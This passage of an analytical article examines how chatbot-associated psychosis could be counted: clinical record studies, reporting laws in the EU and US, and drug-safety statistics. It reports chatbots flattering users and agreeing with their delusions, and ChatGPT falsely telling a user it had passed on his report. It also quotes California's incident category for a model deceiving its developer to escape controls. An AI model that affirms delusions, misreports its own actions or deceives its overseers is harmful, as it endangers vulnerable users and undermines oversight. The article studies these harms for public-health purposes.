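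The researchers reported 28 cases of harm from chatbots. They would have reported 56 if they had counted every delusion about AI, including those of patients with "no documented use" of chatbots. But "no documented use" could mean that nobody asked, so some of these patients may belong with the reported cases.

*Пациенты с ИИ-психозом чаще всего испытывали психоз впервые* (Лищук, 2026) reports that first episodes of psychosis were significantly more common among patients with chatbot-associated delusions than among those with neutral use (p = 0.006) or delusions about AI (p = 0.03). The patients with chatbot-associated delusions were also younger, but did not differ significantly from the others in past psychiatric admissions, prescriptions or suicide attempts. Julia Sheffield, one of the investigators, told Psychiatric News that people in early psychosis are vulnerable to chatbots because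 "they are hungry for answers" about what is happening to them.

Lee (2026) offers a more mundane explanation in *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가*, which is that first-episode patients may have longer initial interviews, so their chatbot use is more likely to be recorded. Longer interviews alone can't explain the result, because they should also have turned up neutral chatbot use in first-episode patients, and the notes recorded only three such cases. But clinicians have more reason to look for a trigger when someone becomes psychotic for the first time. When a patient who has been ill for ten years relapses, a missed prescription may seem a sufficient explanation. Clinicians could therefore blame chatbots more often in first episodes even if chatbots were equally harmful in first episodes and relapses.

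The result also doesn't show that chatbots are riskier for people in a first episode than for other patients with psychosis. To compare the risks, researchers would need to know how many patients in each group were using chatbots, including those who came to no harm.

### Catalyst, amplifier, co-author or object

The raters also classified the chatbot's role in each of the 28 cases, using four categories that the researchers had chosen in advance. According to Lehrer's *What is 'AI Psychosis'?*, Flathers, Roux and Torous had proposed these categories in *The Lancet Digital Health*. The examples here are invented.

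| Category | The chatbot's part | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalyst | It sets off new symptoms in somebody who was well | After weeks of long chats, a healthy man comes to believe that he has been chosen to save humanity | 3 |
| Amplifier | It strengthens symptoms that had already begun | A woman suspects that her neighbours are spying on her, and the chatbot agrees | 18 |
| Co-author | It develops a harmful story together with the user | Over hundreds of messages, a man and a chatbot work out the history of a secret war | 0 or 1 |
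| Object | It is what the delusion is about | A woman believes that the chatbot is a conscious being held captive | 6 |

Accounts of the study disagree about the remaining case, which Лищук lists under co-author and Lee leaves unclassified.

Although 17 of the 28 patients were in a first episode, the raters called the chatbot a catalyst in only three cases. So in at least 14 first episodes, they judged that it had done something other than start the illness. This is plausible, because a first psychosis often begins with weeks or months of poor sleep, suspicion and odd ideas before anyone diagnoses it, and a chatbot that becomes involved during that time counts as an amplifier.

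The distinction between catalyst and amplifier depends on when the first symptoms appeared, which patients and families are often unsure about. The raters of the Human Line accounts often disagreed about a similar question. Clinical notes contain more detail than those accounts, but nobody has clinically validated the Vanderbilt rating system. The count of three catalysts is therefore weak evidence that chatbots rarely start a psychosis in a healthy person.

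### Why neither study gives a rate

The 28 Vanderbilt patients are 0.013% of those who received mental health care, or about one in 7,700. The 38 Danish patients are about 0.07% of 54,000 psychiatric patients over nearly three years. OpenAI's figure for ChatGPT users with possible psychosis or mania in a given week is also about 0.07%, but the match is a coincidence because the two figures cover different populations and periods.

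Neither percentage measures the rate of harm, mainly because clinicians seldom ask about chatbots. In Denmark, the notes mentioned chatbots for 126 patients, or 0.23%. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a study of a German outpatient clinic, cites surveys in which roughly 25% to 50% of respondents used chatbots for their mental health, though some of these surveys covered only people who already used chatbots. It adds that there are few comparable estimates for patients. If just a tenth of the Danish patients used a chatbot for any purpose, that would be 5,400 people, and the notes would have mentioned chatbots for about 2% of them.

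Those 2% are not a random sample. At Vanderbilt, the notes described 45 patients with psychosis who used chatbots, and the raters judged that chatbot use had made 28 of them (62%) worse. The Danish figure would be 38 out of 126 (30%). It is much more likely that clinicians write about chatbots mostly when something has gone wrong than that chatbots harm a third or more of the patients who use them.

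Another problem with the Vanderbilt denominator is that it includes everyone who came for depression, anxiety or attention problems, though only patients with psychosis could become cases. If one patient in 20 had a psychotic disorder (an invented figure), the same 28 cases would be 0.26% of those patients, twenty times the share among all patients.

Both studies also miss people who never saw a psychiatrist, or saw one somewhere else. Most of the Human Line accounts mention no hospital stay. The Danish search would have missed a patient whose notes named Gemini or Replika but never used the word "chatbot".

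These omissions make the counts too low, although some of the patients counted might have got worse anyway. Iris Sommer, a researcher quoted by Lee who was not involved in the Vanderbilt study, was surprised by how few cases it found. Such a small number would be reassuring if every clinician had asked every patient about chatbots.

### When clinicians start to notice

The number of Danish notes describing potential harm rose clearly over time. Østergaard attributes part of the rise to growing awareness among the staff who write the notes. This effect resembles stimulated reporting, but it works through what clinicians ask and record, so it can distort even a study that uses no reports from the public.

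Suppose chatbots worsen the delusions of 20 patients at a hospital every year. If clinicians find out about the chatbot in one of these cases in 2023, three in 2024 and eight in 2025, a search of the records will show an eightfold rise, even though the number of patients harmed stayed the same.

The same caution applies to the dates at Vanderbilt. Clinicians recorded 24 of the 28 cases after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and the researchers point to that model's tendency to flatter users. The study covered about 17 months before the release and 23 months after it, so monthly cases rose about 4.5-fold. But Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the number of Americans using chatbots rose about sevenfold between January 2024 and December 2025. That growth could account for the whole increase in cases without any change in risk, and awareness also grew.

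One hospital can also look worse than another because its staff are more interested in chatbot harms. Becker's Behavioral Health mentions a psychologist at Vanderbilt who had seen seven patients in one year whose delusions escalated after long conversations with AI. If all seven are in the study, one clinician contributed a quarter of its cases. A hospital without such a clinician might have had as many affected patients but recorded hardly any.

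### Asking every patient

Searching the records of a defined population counts as active surveillance, but it has the same gaps as a passive system if the records contain only what clinicians chose to ask about. The simplest remedy is to ask every new patient about chatbots, as clinics already do about alcohol. Psychiatric News reports that Shen and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT's responses to psychotic messages, recommend routine questions.

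*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* suggests asking which models patients use, how often, for what purpose, and with what effect on their work and relationships. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI* includes similar topics and adds attachment to the chatbot and the patient's ability to tell what is real. Surveillance would also need the dates when heavy use began and when the first symptoms appeared. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco are developing a longer questionnaire, partly modelled on those for gambling. Its questions include whether patients can still complete tasks without a chatbot and whether they prefer its company to that of their family. These questions are useful for finding dependence, but hours of use per week would be a better measure of exposure.

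If a psychiatric record doesn't mention chatbots, the patient may never have used one, or nobody may have brought it up. Clinicians who ask about chatbot use should record a "no" as carefully as a "yes". Researchers would then know how many of the patients asked were users, and could check whether heavy use is more common among patients with a first episode of psychosis than among patients of the same age with other complaints.

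A standard code for chatbot use would let analysts count patients without reading millions of notes. "AI psychosis" is not an official diagnosis, and the Vanderbilt patients with chatbot-associated delusions were more likely than the others to be diagnosed with unspecified psychosis, which doesn't help analysts find them. The code should record chatbot use separately from the diagnosis, so that clinicians can enter it without deciding whether the chatbot caused the problem. If they used the code only when they suspected the chatbot, the coded data would have the same bias as the free-text notes.

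Asking patients about chatbot use would itself cause a jump in recorded cases, so hospitals would need to note when each clinic began asking. If clinics started in different months and recorded cases rose in each one just after it started, the question would be the likely cause. A rise in all of them at once would suggest another cause, such as a news story or a new model.

### Adding the conversations

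Clinicians cannot always judge what happened from what patients tell them. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, notes that some patients mention the chatbot but not what they shared with it. In the UCSF study, psychiatrists will be able to read the chatbot conversations.

UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?* (autumn 2026) reports that UCSF researchers are inviting patients at the university's psychiatric clinics to submit their chat logs, which the team will compare with what it knows about each patient's mental health. López González reports in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* that the team is working with Stanford and will also use patients' histories and treatment records. Karthik Sarma, who leads the study, hopes to find markers in the logs that show when somebody is in a crisis. Companies might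 use these markers to restrict access or alert a child's parents.

This study improves on Moore and colleagues' analysis of 19 donated logs, because the patients' diagnoses will come from clinicians and because patients with depression or other illnesses can take part too. It won't produce a rate, since patients choose whether to send their logs, and those who are paranoid about surveillance or still regard the chatbot as a confidant may be the least willing. It also excludes heavy users who never needed psychiatric care. The study may be most useful for surveillance because it can date the stages of an illness. A log shows when the patient began spending more hours with the chatbot and when the first strange belief appeared, and the treatment record shows when the patient became unwell enough for others to notice.

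### Comparing patients with themselves

Heavy users differ from light users in ways that researchers can't fully measure. A self-controlled study avoids much of this problem by comparing each person's periods of heavy use with their own periods of light use. Genes, childhood and earlier psychiatric history are the same in both periods, so they can't explain a difference. The study includes only people who became ill, so it is much smaller than the cohorts of millions that an ordinary comparison could need.

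Suppose that researchers have logs and medical records for 100 people, each of whom had one psychotic episode during a particular year. Each person used a chatbot heavily for 13 weeks of that year and lightly for the other 39. If heavy use made no difference, about a quarter of the episodes, or 25, should begin in heavy weeks. Suppose that 50 do. The 100 people had 1,300 heavy weeks and 3,900 light weeks between them, so the ratio of the two rates is

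(50/1,300) / (50/3,900) = 3

with a 95% interval of about 2.0 to 4.4. An episode was three times as likely to begin in a heavy week as in a light one.

Unfortunately, early psychosis could produce almost the same result. Sarma has a patient who takes a lot of showers when becoming manic. The showers are a symptom of the mania, and heavy chatbot use might be one too. Suppose that chatbots have no effect, so that 25 episodes fall in heavy weeks and 75 in light ones. But 25 of those 75 people become sleepless and excited two weeks before anyone diagnoses them, and spend those weeks talking to a chatbot all night. Their episodes now count as following heavy use, and 50 weeks move from the light total to the heavy one:

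(50/1,350) / (50/3,850) ≈ 2.9

This is reverse causation, and by the same calculation showers would look dangerous.

Researchers can reduce the problem by ignoring heavy use that began in, say, the last month before the first symptoms. But *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a paper on how to assess the safety of chatbots, describes users who drift towards delusions "over days or weeks". If the harm develops this way, leaving out the last month would remove much of the real effect along with the heavy use that early illness caused. Logs offer a better check, because researchers can see whether strange beliefs appeared in the user's messages before or after the user began spending more hours with the chatbot. Even then, a person may have been suspicious or elated for weeks without typing anything that shows it.

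Self-controlled studies also do not control for causes that change from week to week. *You're Not Crazy* describes a 26-year-old woman, treated at UCSF, who had never been psychotic before. She was taking a prescribed stimulant and first turned to a chatbot after building up a 36-hour sleep deficit while on call. A self-controlled study would control for her family history but not for the lost sleep, which came just before the chatbot use and can contribute to psychosis even without a chatbot. Heavy chatbot use may then cause further sleep loss. An interview published by Harvard (2026) notes that even when AI seems to be the catalyst, people have often been staying up all night and withdrawing from others.

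Counting the weeks after an episode as light chatbot use would also make light use look safer than it is. Many patients stop using chatbots when they enter hospital, and someone already under treatment is unlikely to have another first episode. Researchers can compare only the weeks before the episode, but they then have to account for the general growth in chatbot use, which makes use heavier in later weeks for almost everyone. They could measure that growth in people who stayed well.

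Changes in use that the patient did not choose would be more informative. If a company imposed a daily time limit, heavy users would cut their hours whether or not they were becoming ill. If new episodes then fell among heavy users, with no similar fall among light users, early psychosis could not easily explain the drop.

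## What current laws require companies to report

OpenAI published its figures voluntarily, and the patients at UCSF can choose whether to share their logs. Drug companies, however, must pass the reports they receive on to regulators. Several recent laws also require AI companies to report some incidents, and a hypothetical case helps show which harms these laws cover.

A 40-year-old man talks to a general-purpose chatbot for several hours a night. After three months, he believes it is conscious and has chosen him to tell the world. He stops sleeping, and doctors admit him to hospital with delusions. His wife finds the conversations and emails the company that makes the chatbot.

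| Rules, as of December 2026 | Must the company report this case? | Where reports go, and how fast | What the public would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | No, and the duty starts only in December 2027 | National authorities, within 15 days | Nothing required |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (general-purpose models with systemic risk) | Probably, if it suspects that its model was involved | EU AI Office, within 15 days under a voluntary code | Nothing required |
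| California, SB 53 | No | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days | At most a yearly anonymised summary, from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | No, and the act starts only in January 2027 | Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | At most a yearly anonymised summary, from 2028 |
| California, SB 243 | No | Office of Suicide Prevention, yearly from July 2027 | A count of crisis referrals and the company's protocols |
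| US medical device reporting | No, unless the chatbot is a medical device | FDA, usually within 30 days | Individual reports, without patients' names |

None of the AI laws would oblige the man's psychiatrist or his wife to tell anybody.

### Two duties in the European Union

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to report "serious incidents", including any incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to serious harm to a person's health. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) says that serious harm can include a condition that requires hospital treatment or a psychological disease that impairs day-to-day functioning. The man's illness would meet both criteria.

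But Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems. These include AI for listed uses, such as hiring, policing and access to essential services, and AI in certain products that the EU already regulates. General conversation is not a listed use. A chatbot sold as a treatment for depression could be high-risk because it would be a medical device. Even then, Article 73 would cover only breaches of fundamental rights, and the EU's medical device rules would govern the reporting of harm to health.

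Nobody has to report anything under Article 73 yet. The duty was due to start in August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus, postponed it when it entered into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines*. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank (Latvijas Banka), gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The bank still lists the guidelines as a draft.

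The draft guidance also describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in a system's performance. A chatbot that agreed with the man every night may have performed as its designers planned. One of the guidance's examples is "unexpected system behaviour", which might be broad enough to include his conversations. Drug safety reporting avoids this difficulty because an adverse event does not require a fault in the product.

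Article 55 fits the invented case much better. It requires companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most advanced models, to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. A code of practice sets out how to do this, but companies may show compliance in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission has had the power to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026.

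Commitment 9 of the code, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, explicitly includes serious harm to mental health. A company that has signed the code must send a first report within 15 days of learning that its model was involved in such harm, or within 10 days if somebody died. It must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of doing so.

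The company does not need proof that its model caused the harm, but it must at least "suspect with reasonable likelihood" that it did. This leaves the company a lot of discretion. In the invented figures from the start, the chance that a chatbot had caused a given psychosis was 9% for users in general and 91% for the heaviest 1%. A 9% chance might not count as a reasonable likelihood, but 91% clearly would. Since nobody knows the real figures, two companies could receive the same email and, in good faith, reach different decisions. By contrast, drug companies normally have to treat an unprompted report as a suspected reaction, even if they doubt that the drug was responsible.

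A company might also argue that one man's psychosis has nothing to do with systemic risk, but this seems fairly weak because Commitment 9 of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) refers to harm to "a person's health". In the company's favour, the code mentions public mental health only as an example of a risk to consider, not as one of the four risks that every signatory must assess (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation). The code also describes manipulation as strategic and aimed at large populations or powerful decision-makers, which does not fit a chatbot that flatters one user.

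### What the AI Office would receive

The first report on the man would include the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model and a description of the evidence. Later reports would add the chatbot's messages that led to the harm, the user's inputs, and any related patterns the company had found, such as data on near misses. Most accounts on the Human Line form contain much less. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* says that the Commission's November 2025 template follows the same list.

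The list does not specifically include the man's psychiatric history or his hours of use, which an assessor would want in order to judge his case. It also does not specifically include the number of people using the model, which is needed to calculate a rate.

Counting the reports could also understate the number of incidents. If several similar incidents occur within the reporting period, the company may include them all in its report on the first one. Twelve hospital admissions in two weeks could reach the AI Office as a single report, and analysts would have to read it to learn that there were twelve.

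A bigger problem is that the 15 days begin only when the company learns of the case. In the invented case, the company learns of it from the wife's email. Without that email, it would have the conversations but probably not know about the hospital. Signatories must also look for incidents in police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. These sources are worth checking despite the gaps described earlier.

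It is less clear whether a company becomes "aware" of an incident when its own classifier flags a conversation. It probably does not, because a flag does not establish serious harm. If every flag counted, the AI Office could receive far more reports than its staff could read.

The wife might never find out what happened to her email. Commitment 9 does not require incident reports to be published. Mengesha and colleagues point out that reports under Articles 55 and 73 go to different parts of the EU system, and that nothing requires them to be combined or made public. The AI Office could already hold dozens of reports like this one without outsiders knowing.

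### Catastrophes in California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover the largest AI developers, but they concern a different kind of danger. SB 53, in the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Somebody steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and this results in death or bodily injury.
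- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to escape controls, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have helped make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.

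The man's psychosis meets none of these definitions, so the developer would not have to report it. Nor would it have to report the 14,000 psychoses in the example at the start, because they would be separate incidents, none of which involved a weapon, an autonomous crime or an escape from control.

A death might be harder to classify because SB 53 doesn't define loss of control. A lawyer could argue that a developer had lost control of a model that encouraged a suicide against its instructions. But the act's stated concern is catastrophic risks such as hacking and biological attacks, so a developer would be unlikely to read it that way.

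The man's wife could try to report the case herself. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a portal where both developers and members of the public can confidentially submit critical safety incidents. Her report would have to explain why the incident qualified. The law, as published by Counsel Stack, requires the office to review reports from developers but lets it choose whether to review those from the public.

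CalMatters (2025) reports that nobody can obtain the incident reports through a public records request. Starting in January 2027, the office must send the legislature and the governor an anonymized yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, so a relative's report would be left out if the office had not reviewed it.

The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the act's categories of incident are nearly the same as California's, but developers have 72 hours to report instead of 15 days. The shorter deadline applies only to incidents in those categories. The act allows a new office in the Department of Financial Services to add reporting requirements by regulation, though Wiley does not mention any plan to include psychiatric harm.

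### Crisis referrals are not cases of harm

Another Californian law, SB 243, deals directly with chatbots and mental health. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs, and can sustain a relationship over multiple interactions. This definition could well cover a general-purpose chatbot with a memory, as well as the apps the name suggests, such as Replika. The exception for work tools covers only bots that people use solely for work.

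From 1 July 2027, companies must send California's Office of Suicide Prevention a yearly report on their companion chatbots. The report must include the number of times the company referred a user to a crisis service in the previous calendar year and the company's protocols for dealing with suicidal thoughts. The office will post the data on its website. These requirements were unchanged when the State Assembly analysed a follow-up bill, SB 1119, in 2026.

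The man in the invented case would not appear in this count unless he had also talked about suicide or self-harm. Even for suicide, the count measures how often the chatbot made referrals, not what happened to the users. Suppose that two chatbots each have 1,000 users who express suicidal thoughts once during the year. One refers 900 to a crisis line and the other refers 300, so the first leaves 100 people without a referral and the second leaves 700. A newspaper might well call the first chatbot three times as dangerous, because its company would report three times as many referrals.

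The law also requires companies to count notifications instead of people. If the first chatbot repeated its notice five times to each person, its count would rise from 900 to 4,500. A more sensitive classifier would also raise the count, even if the users hadn't changed.

The totals could be alarmingly large. If ChatGPT made one referral a week for each of the 1.2 million users in OpenAI's suicide estimate, it would make about 62 million a year worldwide. If 18% of users are American, as Mengesha and colleagues assume, and about 12% of Americans live in California, roughly 1.3 million of those referrals would be in the state. This would not mean that ChatGPT had harmed that many Californians.

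An earlier version of the bill would have produced better data. According to a July 2025 California State Assembly analysis, it would have required companies to report how often suicidal thoughts came up, whether the user expressed them or the chatbot prompted them. Outside auditors would also have checked the companies' systems. Neither requirement is in the final law. Companies must still use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal ideation, but the yearly report may contain only the referral count and the protocols, not these measurements.

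SB 243 allows people to sue if a violation of the law injures them, so some individual cases could become public through the courts. As with the news collections, these would mainly be cases where families sue.

### If the chatbot were a medical device

Medical device makers must tell the FDA when they learn that a product may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, usually within 30 days. The FDA puts these reports in a public database after removing patients' names. A similar rule for chatbots would tell the public far more about a single case than any of the AI laws do.

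The man's hospital admission might still not qualify. The American device rules define a serious injury as one that is life-threatening, causes permanent impairment, or needs medical intervention to prevent permanent impairment. Admission alone is not enough, and a company could argue that a psychosis that resolved within weeks did not meet the definition.

The more basic obstacle is that software is a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. A small company that sold a chatbot to treat depression would have to report serious injuries among perhaps a few thousand users. OpenAI has no such duty for ChatGPT, which has more than 900 million weekly users, as long as the company does not offer it as a treatment, even though many people use it as one. Mengesha and colleagues write that by May 2026 the FDA had not approved any AI chatbot to diagnose, treat or cure a mental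 disorder.

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, discussed such products on 6 November 2025. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) limits the topic to products intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent a psychiatric condition. The committee's chair, Ami Bhatt, said at the start that the meeting would not focus on broadly available generative AI tools, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). The discussion therefore largely left out the chatbots involved in nearly all the reports of delusions described so far.

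The FDA notes that the committee considered monitoring after release as one way to reduce the risks. ICT&Health's *FDA assesses AI-driven digital mental health devices* (2025) reports that members warned against underestimating both how hard it is to monitor risks such as suicidal thoughts and how long-term AI use might affect people. Both warnings apply at least as strongly to general-purpose chatbots, which people can use for months without any clinician knowing.

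Britain also uses the maker's intended purpose to decide whether software is a medical device. The MHRA's Yellow Card scheme accepts reports about drugs and medical devices, including software, but a general-purpose chatbot is not a medical device merely because somebody uses it for therapy.

### What the attorneys general asked for

On 9 December 2025, American attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Character.AI's developer, about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". The letter had 42 signatories, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General in Letter* (2025). The attorneys general asked the companies to commit to a list of safeguards by 16 January 2026 and warned that failing to act might break existing state laws, but the letter creates no duty to report.

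Several requests in the attorneys general's letter, which the Iowa Attorney General published, resemble the rules for data breaches. Storyboard18 wrote that the attorneys general wanted companies to treat mental health incidents much as they treat cybersecurity breaches, though the letter does not make this comparison. The attorneys general asked companies to keep a public log of incidents and corrections, publish how quickly they respond (within 24 hours for high-risk outputs, for example), and directly notify users who had received harmful outputs. They also asked for summary statistics on complaints about sycophancy and for tested complaint channels. Such a test might have caught the problem Allan Brooks ran into when ChatGPT falsely told him it had passed on his report.

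If companies followed the letter, the public could learn something about the invented case, but perhaps not that anyone had been hospitalized. The attorneys general define a delusional output as one that is false or likely to mislead the user, including one in which the chatbot presents itself as human-like. Both a wrong opening time for a restaurant and a claim to be conscious would fit this definition. A log of such outputs could be very long and still contain no adverse events, because it would list what chatbots wrote without recording whether anyone became ill.

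Notifying users could produce better information about harm, since some of them would reply. It would also prompt more reports, as television coverage did in New Zealand, so companies would need to record the date of each notice.

The attorneys general also say that many of their offices have received similar complaints. Some of these may describe hospital admissions that no company was required to report, but the letter gives no count or breakdown of the complaints.

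## Which statistical methods carry over to chatbots

Even if companies had to report every case like the hypothetical man's, analysts would still have to distinguish harms caused by chatbots from coincidences. Statisticians developed the usual methods for drugs and vaccines, and most depend on features of medicines that chatbots lack.

| What the methods need | Drugs and vaccines | General-purpose chatbots | What suffers most |
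|---|---|---|---|
| Many products to compare | Thousands in one database | A handful, with most users on ChatGPT | Disproportionality |
| A known dose | A daily tablet or a single injection | Anything from a recipe to months of all-night conversations | Counting cases in a short period after exposure |
| A stable product | Changes normally need a regulator's approval | Frequent updates under the same name | Comparisons over time |
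| A record of who used it | Prescriptions and vaccination registers | Private accounts with no link to health records | Cohort studies |
| A distinctive event | Folded bowel, or brain clots with low platelets | Psychosis and suicidal thoughts, which are common without chatbots | Conclusions from a few reports |

With the RotaShield vaccine, investigators could count bowel obstructions in the week after each dose. Chatbot use has no equivalent week because it often continues for months. Morrin and colleagues found a median of 12 months among the 64 Human Line accounts that gave a length of use. Someone who talks to ChatGPT every day is always within a day of their last conversation, so any psychosis they develop will closely follow a chat, whatever the cause of the psychosis.

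Chatbot updates make the exposure hard to define. Medsafe approved new fillers in a thyroid tablet on the basis of a study in 36 volunteers. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, each combining many smaller changes, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). A person who used it throughout that year could have talked to six versions with the same name. OpenAI admits its release notes didn't say enough about the changes, so outsiders may not know when each update arrived.

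### When every chatbot causes the same harm

Suppose a regulator's only data are 10,000 reports about chatbots. Chatbot A accounts for 70% of them, and all chatbots cause delusions equally often.

| | Delusions | Any other complaint | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 700 | 6,300 | 7,000 |
| All other chatbots | 300 | 2,700 | 3,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) for chatbot A is

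(700/7,000) / (300/3,000) = 1

It would also be 1 if chatbots caused none of these delusions. A comparison between chatbots can show that one is worse than the others, but it can't detect a harm they all share.

It may not show much even when one chatbot is worse. In the information component, the expected count is based on totals that include the product's own reports. For a product with a share s of all reports, it is s times the total for the event. The observed count can't exceed that total, so

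observed/expected ≤ 1/s

If chatbot A accounts for 70% of all reports, its ratio of observed to expected reports cannot exceed 1/0.7, or about 1.4, even if every report of delusions concerns chatbot A. The Multi-item Gamma-Poisson Shrinker usually requires a value of at least 2, so in practice it would never flag chatbot A. In a drug database, a product that accounts for one report in a thousand has a limit of 1,000. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) has no such limit because it leaves the product out of the comparison group.

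With so few products, a change in one also changes the results for the others. If company A improved its model and delusion reports about its chatbot fell from 700 to 350, the proportional reporting ratio for its competitors would rise from 1 to 1.9, even though their chatbots had not changed.

Cutroneo and colleagues advise against using disproportionality to compare the safety of different drugs. They write that researchers would ideally first have to show that people report problems with each drug equally often. For events with a high background rate, such as heart disease and cancer, they recommend using health records instead. That advice probably applies to psychosis too.

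Disproportionality analysis may be more useful within the reports about a single chatbot. Analysts could check whether delusions make up a larger share of reports from people who had its memory feature on than from people who had it off. Differences between companies would not affect this comparison, but people who leave the memory on may also talk to the chatbot for longer, which could affect the result.

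### Social media and games as comparators

Adding other products to the database would avoid the ratio of 1. Social media and video games are obvious candidates because people also use them for hours, often alone and at night. But the ratio would then depend heavily on what people complain about in those products. Suppose again that 10% of chatbot reports concern delusions. If chatbots are compared with social media, and 1% of social media reports concern delusions because most are about bullying and scams, the PRR for chatbots is 10. If they are compared with games, and only 0.1% of game reports concern delusions because most are about refunds, the PRR is 100, even though chatbots are equally dangerous in both comparisons.

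Social media may also contribute to delusions. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* (Bokhari, Osman and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier review that proposed ways online environments might amplify delusion-like thinking. If social media does this, a comparison with it would hide part of the harm from chatbots, just as comparing cancer drugs with one another can hide the damage they do to the heart. A comparison with games may hide less of the harm, but players probably differ from chatbot users in age and sex, which both affect the risk of psychosis.

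Publicity is the worst problem with either comparator. A family that has read about "AI psychosis" has a reason to blame a chatbot for a son's delusions, but no equally well-known term would lead them to blame a game.

### Coincidental cases among ChatGPT users

The examples so far have used an invented background rate of 20 first psychoses per 100,000 people a year. The real figure seems to be somewhat higher. Jongsma, Turner and colleagues (2019), in *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17*, pooled studies of adults aged 18 to 64 and got 26.6 per 100,000 person-years (95% interval 22.0 to 31.7). If chatbots had no effect on anybody, the expected number of first psychoses in a year among the 900 million weekly users that ChatGPT had in February 2026 would be

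900,000,000 × 26.6/100,000 ≈ 239,000

or about 4,600 a week. By December the number of weekly users had reached about 1.2 billion, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, which raises the total to about 319,000.

This assumes that the same people use ChatGPT all year, are all between 18 and 64 with no earlier psychosis, and live in places with the average rate. None of that is quite true. Teenagers use ChatGPT, and 79% of the studies that Jongsma and colleagues found were from Europe. John-Baptiste Bastien, Ding and colleagues (2022) conclude in *The incidence of non-affective psychotic disorders in low and middle-income countries* that over 87% of the world's population lacks reliable estimates. They found rates for all psychotic disorders ranging from 15.8 per 100,000 in São Paulo to 45.9 in Chengalpattu, India, which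 would give 142,000 and 413,000 cases among 900 million users.

The way researchers count cases matters even more. Jongsma and colleagues found that the rate of non-affective psychoses, the group that includes schizophrenia, was about ten times as high in studies using population registers as in studies counting people who contacted services. The 95% interval is very wide (2.7 to 32), but even a ratio of 2.7 is larger than any effect of chatbots that now seems plausible. Analysts therefore need to take the background rate from the same records in which they count cases.

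Even if only a few of the coincidental cases were reported, the total could look alarming. If relatives blamed ChatGPT and sent a report in one of every thousand such cases, a harmless product would generate about 240 reports a year, more than the 185 accounts from the Human Line form. Those accounts are not necessarily coincidences, since many describe a chatbot agreeing with the delusion, but their number alone is not evidence of harm.

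A real harm could be very hard to see in the total. The one-in-50,000 risk from the earlier examples would raise the total by only 7.5%.

Health officials have faced smaller versions of this problem. Deeks, Lim and colleagues (2011), in *Estimating background rates of Guillain-Barré Syndrome in Ontario*, calculated how many cases of the syndrome to expect by coincidence among people receiving the 2009 pandemic flu vaccine, and how many more to expect if the vaccine caused it. A table of first episodes of psychosis expected among chatbot users, by age, sex and country, would be easy to produce. Its main weakness would be that nobody outside the companies knows how many users are in each group.

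### How many people a cohort study needs

A cohort study compares the rate of psychosis in users with the rate in similar people who don't use chatbots, or use them very little. If r₀ is the rate in the comparison group and r₁ the rate in users, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (r₀ + r₁)/(r₁ − r₀)²

person-years. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Because the difference between the rates is squared, halving it makes the study roughly four times as large. With r₀ at 26.6 per 100,000, the formula gives these sizes:

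| Increase in risk | Person-years per group | Expected cases, comparison group | Expected cases, users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (a doubling) | 88,000 | 24 | 47 |
| 50% | 295,000 | 78 | 118 |
| 25% | 1.06 million | 282 | 353 |
| 10% | 6.2 million | 1,650 | 1,810 |

Studying a harm that affected one user in 50,000 a year would require about 11 million person-years in each group. A doubling of the rate is much easier to detect, and a large health system could enrol enough people if it knew which of them used chatbots.

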